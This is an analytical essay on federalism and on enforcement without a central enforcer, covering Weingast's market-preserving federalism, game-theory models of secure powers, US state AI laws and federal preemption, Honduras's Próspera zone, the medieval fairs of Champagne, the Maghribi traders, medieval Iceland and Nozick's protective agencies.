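Mexico shows how a central government can use money to make its members obey. The Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) governed the country from about 1930 to 2000. *The Performance and Stability of Federalism, Mexican Style* (Weingast 2003) describes how the party kept control of budgets at the centre and withheld money from places that voted for the opposition. Suppose a town values an opposition mayor at 3 but would lose 5 in federal spending by electing one. Its voters choose the PRI, even though they would prefer the opposition. Weingast calls this tragic and brilliant, because citizens help to maintain a regime they dislike.

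The ruling party's control of Mexico broke down when the government ran short of money and opened the economy. Exports and money sent home by migrants gave some towns income the party didn't control, and the towns most closely tied to the American economy were the most likely to defect. Mexico was a federation throughout, but its states had little independent power until they had their own revenue.

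### England, the United States and China

According to the Hoover Institution essay, the world's richest country has been federal for most of the last four centuries: first the Dutch Republic, then England, then the United States. England was never formally a federation, but the essay counts it as one in practice, and Weingast sees federalism as central to England's rise in the eighteenth century.

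After the revolution of 1688, national politicians interfered less in the domestic economy, and local magistrates had considerable say in how strictly to apply old rules on wages and apprenticeships. Guilds still restricted who could practise a trade in many established towns. But a manufacturer could set up in Manchester or Birmingham, where no guild could keep him out, and sell to the whole country because there were no internal customs barriers.

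The nineteenth-century United States fits the conditions more closely. The federal government handled defence, foreign trade and the common market, while the states regulated most of the economy. States also faced hard budget constraints. In the early 1840s eight states defaulted after borrowing heavily for canals, railways and banks. Congress considered taking over their debts but declined, and many states then wrote limits on borrowing into their constitutions.

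China is the most surprising case, since it has one ruling party and no federal constitution. From 1980 Beijing made revenue contracts with the provinces, which handed over an agreed amount or share and kept the rest. Local governments gained more control over investment and firms, and many of them promoted new businesses energetically. *The Economic Role of Political Institutions*, a working paper by Weingast (1992), compared China's reforms with those of the former Soviet Union and attributed part of China's success to its better political foundation. Weingast argued that the provinces' powers were somewhat secure, based partly on events after 1989, when conservative leaders in Beijing tried to take back control of taxes and investment and provincial governors, led by Guangdong's, resisted.

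These cases are suggestive, but they are weak evidence that federalism caused the growth. England had coal and colonies, the United States had a continent of farmland, and China in 1978 had enormous room to catch up. Calling England and China federal "in practice" also makes the theory easier to confirm, because the label came after their success. India, Argentina, Brazil and Mexico are federal by law and did much worse. Weingast answers that they failed some of his five conditions. That is plausible, but with so many conditions and so few countries, it would be hard to prove him wrong.

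Jonathan Rodden and Susan Rose-Ackerman raised a more basic objection in their 1997 article *Does Federalism Preserve Markets?* They argued that the theory assumes too much about what local politicians want. A governor may stay in office by rewarding a few powerful supporters, even if the state grows poorer. Competition also protects some owners much better than others. A company choosing a site for a new factory can play states off against each other, but it can't easily move the factory once it is built. Above all, Rodden and Rose-Ackerman asked why national politicians would respect the conditions in the first place.

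In 2005, Hongbin Cai and Daniel Treisman added the objection that competition can make government worse in the weaker members of a federation. If some regions start with much better roads, schools or locations, the others may have little chance of attracting investors whatever they do. Their officials may then stop trying and take what they can from the businesses that remain, while competition would still discipline officials in the stronger regions.

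A year later, in *Did Government Decentralization Cause China's Economic Miracle?*, Cai and Treisman examined the main arguments linking China's growth to decentralisation and found none of them convincing. One of these arguments was that provinces could try reforms that Beijing would never have started. Provincial party leaders in Anhui and Sichuan did protect the best-known early experiments, in which families farmed their own plots, but those leaders held their posts at Beijing's pleasure and were allies of reformers there. Cai and Treisman attributed the growth to policies that won out in a contest between pro-market and conservative factions at the centre.

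In 1994 China's central government rewrote the tax system, and its share of government revenue rose from less than a quarter to more than half in a single year. Much of the money went back to the provinces as transfers, but on terms Beijing set. The economy kept growing for decades. China is therefore good evidence that local governments will compete hard when the central government allows it, but it doesn't show that the central government is bound to keep the same arrangement.

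### Two ways a federation fails

Weingast's second condition, that powers be secure, therefore needs its own explanation. *Self-Enforcing Federalism* (de Figueiredo and Weingast 2005) uses game theory to look for one. The centre has to be strong enough to provide common goods and police the members, but not so strong that it takes over all public authority. *Constructing Self-Enforcing Federalism in the Early United States and Modern Russia* (de Figueiredo, McFaul and Weingast 2007) describes the two fundamental dilemmas of federalism as overreach by the centre and shirking by the members. A remedy for either tends to make the other worse.

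To illustrate shirking, suppose each member pays 1 per round into a defence fund. The fund produces defence worth 1.1 for every unit paid, and all members share the benefit equally. If everybody pays, each gains 0.1 per round. The arrangement has a 90% chance of continuing after each round, so members can expect ten rounds and a total gain of 1 each. If anyone stops paying, the others stop too.

In a league of eleven, a member that shirks gets 10 × 1.1 ÷ 11 = 1 in the first round and nothing afterwards, so it gains nothing by shirking. In a league of twelve it gets 11 × 1.1 ÷ 12, slightly more than 1, so it gains by shirking and the league collapses. In an early draft of the article, de Figueiredo and Weingast (1997) give the limit on the number of members as θ(1 − δ)/(1 − δθ), where θ is what the fund produces from each unit (1.1 here) and δ is the weight members put on the next round (0.9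 here). The limit applies only when δθ is less than 1. If the fund produced 1.12 from each unit, a league of any size would hold together.

This result is more encouraging for orders without an enforcer than people might expect, since a modest gain from cooperation can be enough to sustain it. But it assumes that every member can see who has paid. When members can hide their shirking, threats to stop cooperating work much less well, which is the main reason to have a centre that monitors and fines them. The expected fine must exceed the cost of paying, so if the centre catches half of all shirkers, the fine has to be more than twice that cost.

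The centre also needs a reason not to keep the money. If it takes everything, members leave and it gets nothing in later rounds. With a 90% chance of continuing to another round, the centre prefers honesty only if it can keep at least a tenth of the revenue each round, which leaves at most 0.9 of each unit for defence. If each unit spent on defence produces 1.1 in benefits, members get back at most 0.99 for every 1 they pay, and they would do better to leave. The federation works only if the centre also produces defence more efficiently, perhaps because one army costs less than twelve. At 1.2, members would get back up to 1.08. So a centre that polices its members but does nothing better than they could themselves may not be worth its cost.

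The draft also adds exit costs. When leaving is harder, a member will accept a worse deal, and the centre can keep more. The centre will take most from the members that would find it hardest to leave, much as a ruler exploits residents who are trapped. It could also use the army that defends members from outsiders against a member that tries to secede. Members deciding how much power to give the centre must therefore weigh better protection against a weaker position in every later dispute. The model predicts that a centre that designs the federation itself, as Beijing did, will make leaving harder and keep a larger share.

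### When the members can stop the centre

In a separate example, suppose the centre can overreach by taking over a power that belongs to the members, such as the right to tax land, for a one-time gain of 10. Members can respond by withdrawing their cooperation, for example by refusing to collect federal taxes, supply troops or help enforce federal law. If they all do this, the centre loses 4 in every later round. The chance of continuing after each round is again 90%, so the centre can expect nine more rounds and a total loss of 4 × 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 36.

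With eight members of equal importance, the result depends on how many resist.

| Members resisting | Loss per round | Expected loss | Gain from overreaching | Does overreaching pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 36 | 10 | No |
| 3 | 1.5 | 13.5 | 10 | No |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 10 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 10 | Yes |

The centre is equally strong in every row, but it respects the limit on its power when it expects at least three members to resist and ignores it when it expects two.

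Resistance is hard to organise because a state that stops cooperating may itself lose federal money and protection, and if it acts alone it loses them for nothing. Each member will therefore want to know what the others will do. Members may also disagree about whether the centre has done anything wrong. One state may see the new land tax as a seizure of power, while another sees it as a sensible reform.

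A constitution can solve this problem if it is clear. In the draft, members vote before the game starts on the minimum the centre must give them to avoid punishment. The vote works by telling each member when the others will act, so that they all act at once, and the centre knows this in advance. A ban on taxing exports helps in this way because everyone can tell when Congress has broken it. If a clause allows only "reasonable" federal measures, members can argue over whether a measure is reasonable while the centre goes ahead with it.

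The nullification crisis in the United States shows what happens to a member that acts alone. In 1832 South Carolina declared federal tariffs void within its borders. None of the other 23 states joined it, even though much of the South disliked the tariffs. At President Andrew Jackson's request, Congress authorized him to use force, but it also agreed to lower the tariffs gradually, and South Carolina gave up its claim. Its resistance won a concession but couldn't establish a right to ignore federal law.

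China's 1994 tax reform shows how a central government can avoid united opposition by negotiating with its members separately. Vice-premier Zhu Rongji spent the autumn of 1993 travelling from province to province, and promised each that its revenue wouldn't fall below an agreed base. Provinces that had helped to block recentralisation a few years earlier had much less reason to resist together once each had its own deal.

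Members may fail to restrain the centre even when they act together. If the centre's leaders expect to lose office soon, they give little weight to later rounds. With a 70% chance of continuing to the next round, the centre expects to lose only about 9.3 from unanimous resistance, which is less than it gains by overstepping. Resistance can also fail if the centre needs its members less. A centre that could raise money and troops without them might lose 1 per round instead of 4, and 9 in total, even if all eight refused to cooperate.

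Successful resistance isn't always good, either. For decades before the Civil War, slave states held about half the seats in the US Senate and could block any law that threatened slavery. Weingast has argued elsewhere that this balance helped keep the union stable. It secured the southern states' powers, but it also kept millions of people enslaved. His conditions protect governments from one another, but a government with secure powers can still mistreat the people it rules.

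### Keeping the market common

Someone must also be responsible for keeping the common market open, because each member has reason to close its own borders. Suppose ten states each have one brewery. A state that shuts out beer from the other nine benefits its own brewer by 5, costs its own drinkers 3, and costs brewers elsewhere 4. Its politicians see a net gain of 2 for the state. When all ten do the same, each state still gains that 2, but its brewer loses 4 in sales to the other states, so every state is 2 worse off than under free trade. No state can improve its position by reopening alone.

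Before the United States constitution came into force in 1789, the Articles of Confederation let Congress ask the states for money but not tax, and the states often paid only a fraction of what it asked for. States could also tax goods passing through from their neighbours, as New York and other states with ports did. The new constitution let Congress regulate trade between states, and the Supreme Court relied on that power to strike down state barriers to trade. In 1824, for example, it ended a steamboat monopoly that New York had granted in its own waters.

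A small group of trading partners can sometimes keep trade open without a court by threatening to retaliate against barriers, but this is harder when the barriers look like ordinary rules. West Germany once required fruit liqueurs to contain at least 25% alcohol, which kept out cassis, a weaker French liqueur. The government said the rule protected public health. In 1979 the European Court of Justice rejected that argument and ruled that Germany had to admit cassis because it was lawfully made and sold in France. Without the court, Germany would have decided for itself whether its health argument was valid.

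China's reforms illustrate the risk of giving local governments authority over their economies while the centre does too little to keep trade open between them. During the 1980s, local governments put up roadblocks to stop raw materials such as wool and silk cocoons from reaching factories in other provinces. Alwyn Young argued in 2000 that the reforms had split the country into protected local markets, though other economists dispute how far this went.

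But the power to police trade barriers is dangerous for a pluralist order, because many sincere moral rules also keep products out. California bans the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small pens. Most American pork comes from other states, so farmers in Iowa have to change their methods or lose a large market. Pork producers argued that the law unconstitutionally burdened trade between states. The Supreme Court upheld it in 2023, but the justices were closely divided and gave differing reasons. A community that kept out AI tutors would raise the same question, because it would also shut out the companies that sell them. The court or other body that settled such disputes would decide how much communities may differ from one another.

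### American states and their AI laws

The dispute over state AI laws in the United States tests whether states' powers are secure when the federal government has strong reasons to want them back. Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, has a similar purpose but a shorter reporting deadline, 72 hours instead of 15 days in most cases. Illinois has concentrated on uses of AI, limiting its role in hiring and therapy.

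The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a lobby group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The association wants a single national standard. Its economist estimates that overriding state laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, but the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions.

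In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The administration then tried to act without Congress. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The order also denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, sought comment on a statement that federal rules already override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the commission has no authority to override state law.

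Colorado gave up much of its AI law before any court had ruled on it. The state passed a broad law in 2024, but after the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued, it replaced the law with a weaker one that mainly requires companies to give notice. EPIC says the replacement dropped many important safety and testing requirements. Federal pressure wasn't the only reason for the change, since local businesses had objected to the original law and the governor had doubts about it when he signed it. Still, the centre can threaten litigation with little effort, and a state that faces the threat alone may decide that its law isn't worth defending.

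Congress could do much more, because a valid federal statute overrides state laws that conflict with it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports on a June draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers for transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting, which are close to the subjects of the laws in California and New York.

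In November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Trahan then published an outline of a revised bill with "floor preemption", which would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal law does and override weaker ones. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes. As of early December, Congress had passed no law overriding the states, and the full text of the revised bill hadn't appeared.

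The states have therefore kept their powers so far because of their influence over Congress, which the 99 to 1 vote showed, rather than because of the threat in the worked game. American states can make some federal policies hard to carry out by refusing to help, as many have done with the federal ban on marijuana. But that tactic is of little use here, because a company that wants to ignore California's AI law only needs a federal court to rule that it may, and the court doesn't need California's cooperation. A different majority in Congress might not respect the states' influence.

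They have also begun to agree on where to draw the line between federal and state authority. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* describes bipartisan recommendations that the National Governors Association issued in November. Washington would oversee national and international risks, and states would govern how people use AI in areas that states already oversee. Members need an agreed line if they are to resist together. But this one would protect Illinois's hiring rules much better than California's and New York's laws on the most powerful models, because the dangers of those models cross state borders.

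Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, took a similar position at a debate reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, but because Congress hasn't acted, his own state bill would make AI companies publish safety protocols and report incidents. He objected to a three-year ban on such state laws, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI". Matt Schruers, who heads the industry association, answered that companies face contradictory rules, such as laws that require them to verify users' ages and laws that restrict the personal data they would need to do it.

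Both men have a point, and Weingast's conditions don't settle the dispute, because Fiefia is defending one of them, local authority over the economy, and Schruers is defending another, the common market. A federal floor would be a compromise. It would stop states from competing by offering weaker protection, but companies might still face fifty different sets of stricter rules. A federal court would probably have to decide whether a given state law is stricter than the federal one, so a rule designed to protect the states would still rely on the centre to apply it.

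### Próspera

Próspera, a much smaller community, has had far less protection. It is a private "startup city" in Honduras, with land on the island of Roatán and near the mainland port of La Ceiba. A company runs it under its own published laws, and arbitration is the default for most disputes over contracts and property, according to Mondaq's *Arbitration In Próspera*. It is one of the few recent attempts to create the kind of new, self-governing community that many pluralist plans assume.

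*Torna l’offensiva per privatizzare intere porzioni del Paese*, an article on PeaceLink, an activist site opposed to Honduras's zones, says that the country's Supreme Court struck down an earlier version of them in 2012. Congress then removed four judges who had opposed that version and changed the constitution in January 2013 to allow the present type, known as ZEDEs. Only three ZEDEs ever operated. Many Hondurans saw them as a gift of national territory to foreign investors, and in 2022, under a new president, Congress repealed the law that authorised them.

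In September 2024 the Supreme Court declared the zones unconstitutional. The judges were unanimous on this, but only a majority of eight to seven held that the zones were void from the beginning, according to El Heraldo's *La PGR espera que Próspera busque conciliación con el Estado de Honduras*. The second vote matters to investors because it suggests that they never had the rights they relied on.

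La Prensa's *El futuro de las Zedes sigue pendiente de una solución legal* reported in October 2026 that companies in the zones still operate, but without the legal terms that attracted them. Próspera's chief executive, Erick Brimen, says the project had about 600 registered companies and 3,500 jobs at its peak. He argues that the law promised a transition of at least ten years and that investment treaties protect existing investors for at least fifty. Juan Carlos Barrientos, a Honduran constitutional lawyer, replies that the court may annul a law retroactively and that nobody has expropriated the companies' property. He accepts that they have grounds for an international claim, but says they must prove how much they lost.

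Próspera had no fellow members whose resistance could make it harder for Honduras to break the promise. It instead took its case to ICSID, the World Bank's centre for disputes between investors and states. It first claimed about $10.7 billion, close to a third of Honduras's annual GDP, and later reduced this to about $1.63 billion. Honduras withdrew from ICSID in August 2024, but pending cases continued. The country rejoined on 16 August 2026 under President Nasry Asfura, who hopes to reassure investors. El Heraldo's *Honduras regresa al Ciadi el 16 de agosto tras casi dos años* quotes an arbitration expert who expects a decision in Próspera's case in 2028.

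That timing may be one reason the treaties didn't prevent the repeal. The politicians who voted for it in 2022 could expect the political benefit at once, while a later government would have to pay any award. In the worked game, they correspond to a centre that gives little weight to future rounds.

The present government's position is unclear. The attorney general's office says it must enforce the court's ruling but is open to a settlement. It has also filed a complaint against two people linked to Próspera, after which the company proposed talks, as reported in El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026). In *Próspera*, an editorial for the Honduran station Radio Progreso, Pineda (2026) condemns an agreement of 17 July 2026 in which the economic development secretary recognised Próspera as an intermediary with international investors.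 Pineda asks how the government can legitimise an unconstitutional zone. Pineda also objects that Próspera plans to promote investment, including data centres, on land of the Garífuna, an Afro-Indigenous people, without consulting them first.

The Garífuna complaint makes it harder to see Próspera simply as a community wronged by the central government. A promise that nobody could revoke for fifty years would have bound neighbours and future voters who had no part in making it. Communities need secure powers to plan ahead, but the case for honouring a charter is weaker when the government that granted it first had to remove the judges who were blocking it.

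Arbitration also can't force Honduras to grant Próspera's main request, which, according to the expert in El Heraldo's report, is to keep operating with the rights it had under the old law. Under the ICSID treaty, courts in other member countries must enforce an award of money like one of their own judgments, so they could seize some Honduran assets abroad. They have no such duty to enforce an order to restore the zone, and no foreign army would enforce it either.

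## Enforcement shared among many

If Próspera wins money from Honduras, one tribunal will have made the award, and courts in many countries will have to enforce it without a world police force. If communities could handle every wrong between them this way, they might not need a central enforcer.

### One judge and two buyers

*What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast 2011; final version 2012) gives the most careful theory of this idea. Gillian Hadfield is an economist and legal scholar, and Weingast is the theorist of market-preserving federalism. Most economists assume that law means rules a government enforces. Hadfield and Weingast require only that some identifiable body deliberately decides which acts are wrong, and that people mostly avoid those acts because they expect a penalty. In their model, ordinary people acting separately do all the punishing.

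The model has one seller who trades indefinitely with two buyers. The buyers pay in advance, and occasionally the seller gets a chance to save money by short-changing one of them. Neither buyer cares what happens to the other, and they can punish the seller only by not buying for a round.

Suppose a buyer pays 10 for something that costs the seller 6 to deliver properly, so each honest sale earns the seller 4. Everyone values the next round at 0.9 times the present one.

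| Buyers who boycott next round | Seller saves by cheating once | Seller loses next round | Does cheating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 | Yes |
| One | 6 | 3.6 | Yes |
| Both | 6 | 7.2 | No |

A buyer can protect herself only if the other buyer gives up a purchase over a wrong that did not harm the other buyer. This is true whenever the seller's cost lies between δP/(1 + δ) and 2δP/(1 + 2δ), where P is the price and δ is the weight on the next round. Here that range is 4.74 to 6.43.

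The buyers may also disagree about what counts as cheating. A delivery three days late may be worthless to a buyer who keeps almost no stock, but hardly noticeable to one with a full warehouse. If each boycotts over her own idea of cheating, the seller faces only lone boycotts, which he can withstand. He also can't predict what will trigger a boycott, so he couldn't avoid one even if he wanted to.

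Hadfield and Weingast therefore add a third party with no power to punish. It hears complaints and announces whether the seller's conduct was wrongful, using reasoning that everyone can follow. Their examples include village elders, rabbinical teaching, the English common law and the US Supreme Court. Both buyers boycott for one round whenever this body declares a wrong, and otherwise they buy. The seller knows this, so he avoids conduct the body would condemn.

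A self-interested buyer joins a boycott on someone else's behalf to show that she still supports the system. Nobody else can tell how well the rulings suit her, so if she buys when she should be boycotting, the other buyer and the seller conclude that she has given up on the rulings. The threat of a joint boycott then disappears, and she loses its protection too.

A buyer may give up little by joining. Suppose the product is worth 15 to her and the seller gets a chance to cheat her in one round out of five. She gains 2 per round on average without protection and 5 with full protection. She therefore loses 2 by skipping a round, while full protection gains her an extra 3 in every later round, or 27 in total after discounting. If she is sure the other buyer will join, she will take part even if the rulings condemn only 8% of what she regards as cheating. If she gave the next round only half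 the weight of the present one, the rulings would have to condemn two thirds of it.

Communities that share few values could therefore support the same judge if they expect to keep dealing with one another. Communities that rarely meet would need a judge whose views were much closer to their own.

In this model, shared judgement matters more than a police force because the buyers already have enough power to hurt the seller but lack a way to use it at the same time and for the same reason. Police officers wouldn't solve that, since somebody would still have to tell them which deliveries were wrongful. Buyers will also stop supporting rulings that they can't predict or that favour one side, so the judge has to be consistent, neutral and open to argument, qualities that philosophers associate with the rule of law. Hadfield and Weingast doubt that a system relying only on central force would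 necessarily have them.

But the rulings need to satisfy only those whose help in punishing is necessary. Hadfield and Weingast give the example of two elite buyers and a peasant buyer. If the two elite buyers can deter the seller alone, the judge can ignore wrongs done to the peasant and the order will still hold. Small and poor communities could easily end up in the peasant's position. The seller in the model also can't retaliate, whereas a boycotted community might have an army. The proof shows that such an order could last once people believe in it, but not how they would come to believe in it.

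### The judge at the fairs

Weingast had worked on a simpler version of the problem two decades earlier. In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) studied how medieval merchants from distant places trusted one another when no state could enforce their contracts across Europe. Traders in a small group hear who has cheated and stop dealing with him, but in a large group they don't hear, so a cheat can always find a new victim.

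In their model, a judge keeps a record of cheats. Before a deal, each trader pays the judge to find out whether the other has an unpaid judgment against him, and if so they don't trade. Only a trader who has made this enquiry can complain if his partner then cheats him, so each trader has a private reason to buy the information on which everyone's safety depends. The judge can award damages but can't collect them. He records any unpaid award, and nobody trades with the merchant who owes it until he pays.

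Their most demanding example shows how this could work. An honest trade earns each side 1, an enquiry costs one third, and cheating an honest partner earns 7. If the victim complains, at a cost of 3, the judge orders the cheat to pay 6. Half of this is lost in transferring the assets, so the victim receives 3 and just covers the cost of complaining. Future honest trade would bring the cheat two thirds per round after the cost of enquiries, which is worth 6 in total if he gives each round 0.9 of the weight of the one before. He therefore has just enough reason to pay. After paying, he has made 1 by cheating, the same as he would have made honestly. If trade were any less frequent, he would cheat and refuse to pay.

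The judge could also threaten to record a false judgment against an honest merchant unless the merchant bribes him. Milgrom and colleagues show that merchants may refuse, because anyone who pays once can expect more demands. A judge whose threats drive merchants away also loses his fees. But this protection is weaker than the protection against cheating. With the numbers above, a merchant who refuses the bribe loses this round's trade and keeps future trade worth 6. A merchant who pays the bribe and then cheats his partner makes about 6.67 minus the bribe, so he would pay any bribe below about 0.67. Milgrom and colleagues think it would be even harder to stop the judge from taking money to hide a real judgment.

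The paper's example is the fairs of Champagne, in what is now north-eastern France, where Flemish cloth merchants met Italian spice traders in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. Even by its account, the fairs controlled entry and jailed merchants caught cheating there, so the voluntary part of the system mattered mainly after a merchant had gone home.

Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, found a much larger role for the state. The counts of Champagne ran four levels of courts, and from the 1170s they appointed special wardens for the fairs. By the 1260s the wardens could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people. When Piacenzans robbed some Italian merchants on their way to the fairs in 1242–3, the threat of a boycott came from a single ruler, the count, who said he would ban every merchant from Piacenza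 unless the victims received compensation.

The fairs did have several kinds of court. Merchants could also take disputes to town courts and, for part of the year, to church courts. One priory in Provins had jurisdiction for a week each year, and its court was so popular that it sat until midnight on the last day. Edwards and Ogilvie think this competition gave the courts a reason to be impartial. But the competing courts worked under a count who earned a great deal from the fairs and had no merchants of his own to favour. After Champagne passed to the French crown in 1285, policy changed. The tax yield of five of the six fairs fell from 8,383 livres in 1296 to 3,320 two years later. Edwards and Ogilvie attribute both the rise and the decline of the fairs to what rulers did.

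Historians have also questioned whether medieval merchants had a shared body of law. The legal historian Emily Kadens argued in 2012 that what later writers called the law merchant was largely a mixture of contracts, local statutes and local customs. If she is right, the merchants traded without the shared judgement that Hadfield and Weingast's theory requires.

### The Maghribi traders

The economic historian Avner Greif found what looked like a better example in the eleventh-century Mediterranean. The Maghribi traders were Jewish merchants from the Muslim west who relied on agents in distant ports. An agent in Palermo could report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference, and a merchant in Cairo had no easy way to find out. On Greif's account, the traders hired only one another as agents, shared news by letter, and never again hired anyone who had cheated one of them.

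Greif explained in 1993 why merchants would refuse to hire an agent who had cheated somebody else. An agent with a clean record has future jobs to lose, so modest pay keeps him honest. An agent with a bad record expects few other offers, so he has less to lose by cheating again, and an employer would have to pay him more. Each merchant therefore prefers clean agents for his own sake. This makes the boycott more stable than one that relies on people proving their loyalty to it, because nobody has to make a sacrifice.

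Whether the group existed in this form is disputed. Nearly all the evidence comes from letters and legal papers found in a storeroom attached to a Cairo synagogue. In *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, Edwards and Ogilvie (2008) used the same documents as Greif and found that the traders went to Jewish courts, to Muslim judges and sometimes to the sultan. Muslim authorities occasionally sent soldiers to make a debtor pay. In the published version of the paper, Edwards and Ogilvie say that none of Greif's examples shows that such a coalition existed, though they accept that some traders formed a network of trusted associates that helped enforce agreements.

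Greif replied in *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* (2008) that the law played only a marginal part in controlling overseas agents. He based this on a quantitative analysis of all available primary sources and objected that many of the legal actions his critics cited had nothing to do with trade.

The two sides disagree partly about whether reputation or courts did more to enforce agreements. S. D. Goitein, the leading scholar of the letters, wrote that overseas trade rested largely on trust and friendship, but that formal partnerships usually accompanied the informal dealings. His account is consistent with reputation handling most cases and courts handling the worst ones. Because the Maghribi traders always had courts, their example can't show how well reputation would work without them.

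### Iceland

Medieval Iceland comes closer to a real test, because it had courts and no executive. The economist David Friedman described its institutions in a 1979 article, *Private Creation and Enforcement of Law*. Settlers, mostly from Norway, founded the Althing in about 930 as a general assembly that made laws and housed the main courts. Iceland had no king, army or police force, and its only paid official was the lawspeaker, who recited a third of the law each year.

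Each householder attached himself to one of a few dozen chieftains, who represented him at the assembly and supported him in disputes. He could switch to another chieftain without moving house. A chieftaincy was private property that its owner could sell or lend. A victim, or the victim's family, had to bring the case and carry out the verdict. Most verdicts required the wrongdoer to pay the victim. A wrongdoer who refused became an outlaw. Anyone could kill him without penalty, and sheltering him was an offence.

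This is close to Hadfield and Weingast's design, with one body of law and many separate enforcers. It also partly solved the peasant's problem, because a victim too weak to pursue a case could transfer the claim to somebody stronger, who kept some or all of the payment. Friedman thought this protected the poor, because whoever harmed them still risked a lawsuit from a powerful neighbour. But the historian William Ian Miller, in his study of Icelandic feuds, stresses how much the outcome of a case depended on the support each side could gather. Slaves and servants also could not choose their own chieftain.

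The order lasted for more than three centuries, far longer than most constitutions. By the early thirteenth century, a few families had acquired most of the chieftaincies, and in some areas householders no longer had a real choice of chieftain. The families fought a series of civil wars while the king of Norway played them off against one another. Between 1262 and 1264, the Icelanders agreed to accept the king's rule and pay him taxes. Friedman estimated that even in the order's last fifty years, the rate of killings per head was about the same as the murder rate in the United States when he was writing. But much of what we know about Icelandic violence comes from sagas, which are uncertain evidence for his estimate.

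Friedman blamed the collapse on the concentration of wealth and the foreign idea of kingship. Chieftains who had once fought over who owed what to whom were, by the end, fighting over who would rule Iceland. Some scholars also blame the tithe, a church tax introduced in the 1090s. Many chieftains owned the churches that received it, so they gained an income that didn't depend on attracting followers. In the model of rulers and members, this lowered the retention value of a householder.

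Iceland shows that distributed enforcement can keep order for generations among people who share a language, a law and, for much of the period, a religion. The surrounding ocean also protected Iceland, so for most of that time it hardly needed an army. When a stronger outside power sought control, no Icelandic institution was responsible for resisting it.

### Why many protectors might become one

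A handful of families ended up holding Iceland's few dozen chieftaincies. Robert Nozick had argued five years before Friedman's article that this kind of concentration is a general tendency. His framework for utopia assumes a minimal state, and the first part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) explains how such a state could arise without anybody planning it.

People without a government would hire agencies to protect them. Suppose clients of two agencies quarrel and the agencies disagree about who is right. If they fight and one usually wins, the loser's clients will switch to the winner. If each usually wins near its own headquarters, people will move or change agencies until each agency has its own territory. If the two are evenly matched, they will tire of expensive battles and accept a common judge. In every case, almost everyone in an area ends up under one system, which Nozick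 calls the dominant protective agency.

This happens because protection, unlike most products, is worth less when others have something better. A family with the second-best protector loses whenever it quarrels with a client of the best one. The dominant agency then stops outsiders from punishing its clients by methods it considers unreliable, and it owes those outsiders protection in return. Nozick thinks it is a minimal state by that point.

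The economist Tyler Cowen argued in 1992 that the agencies could reach the same result without fighting. Since arbitration is cheaper than war, they would form a network with common procedures and act together against any agency that refused to use them. But the members could use the same power to fix prices and shut out honest newcomers who charged less, much as a government does. In *The Costs of Cooperation* (1999), Cowen and Daniel Sutter generalized this point, arguing that people who can cooperate to provide something good without a government can use the same ability to collude.

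Friedman replied in 1994 that the agencies need no network, because each pair can make its own contract naming an arbitrator, as firms do with suppliers. An agency that refused to arbitrate with a cheap newcomer would also hurt itself, because its own clients' disputes with the newcomer's clients would go unsettled.

In *Networks, Law, and the Paradox of Cooperation* (2003), Bryan Caplan and Edward Stringham also distinguish cooperation that is self-enforcing from cooperation that members have to police. A bank that ignored the common standard for cash cards would only lose customers, so banks don't need to police one another. A price-fixing agreement does need policing, because each member gains by secretly undercutting the rest. They think arbitration is self-enforcing like the cash-card standard, so an industry could settle disputes by arbitration and still be unable to fix prices.

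Hadfield and Weingast's model gives some support to Cowen and Sutter, because the mechanism it describes works against any conduct the punishers want to punish. Suppose ten agencies each protect 1,000 people at a cost of 100 per person and agree to charge 150, so each makes 50,000 a year. If one cuts its price, the other nine can refuse to arbitrate with it, which costs each of them, say, 20,000 in a year of unsettled disputes. If competition would otherwise wipe out their profits, and each believes that the cartel needs its support, each will accept that one-time loss to keep earning 50,000 a year. Once the agencies treat price-cutting as a wrong, a boycott works as well against it as against theft.

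With a thousand agencies, the cartel probably fails. No agency's support is decisive, so each would rather keep arbitrating with the price-cutter and leave the boycott to others. But a boycott of a bandit agency would fail for the same reason if the bandit robbed only other agencies' clients. Friedman and his allies can answer that agencies have a reason to fight a bandit that robs their own clients. That reason is enough only if the bandit isn't much stronger than the average agency.

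The dispute therefore depends on how much size helps in the use of force. Friedman wrote in *The Machinery of Freedom* that two or three agencies covering the whole United States might well conspire against their customers, but that ten thousand could not. His argument requires small agencies to be about as effective as large ones, while Nozick's requires a larger agency to keep winning until no others are left.

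Cowen assumes less than Nozick does. Even if small agencies fight as well as large ones, each member gains more from the network as more agencies join, and staying outside becomes a greater disadvantage. Friedman's argument therefore also depends on separate contracts between pairs of agencies working about as well as a network. A hundred agencies would need 4,950 such contracts, and ten thousand would need nearly 50 million. Agencies would probably adopt standard terms to save effort, and whoever wrote those terms would have some of the power Cowen worries about.

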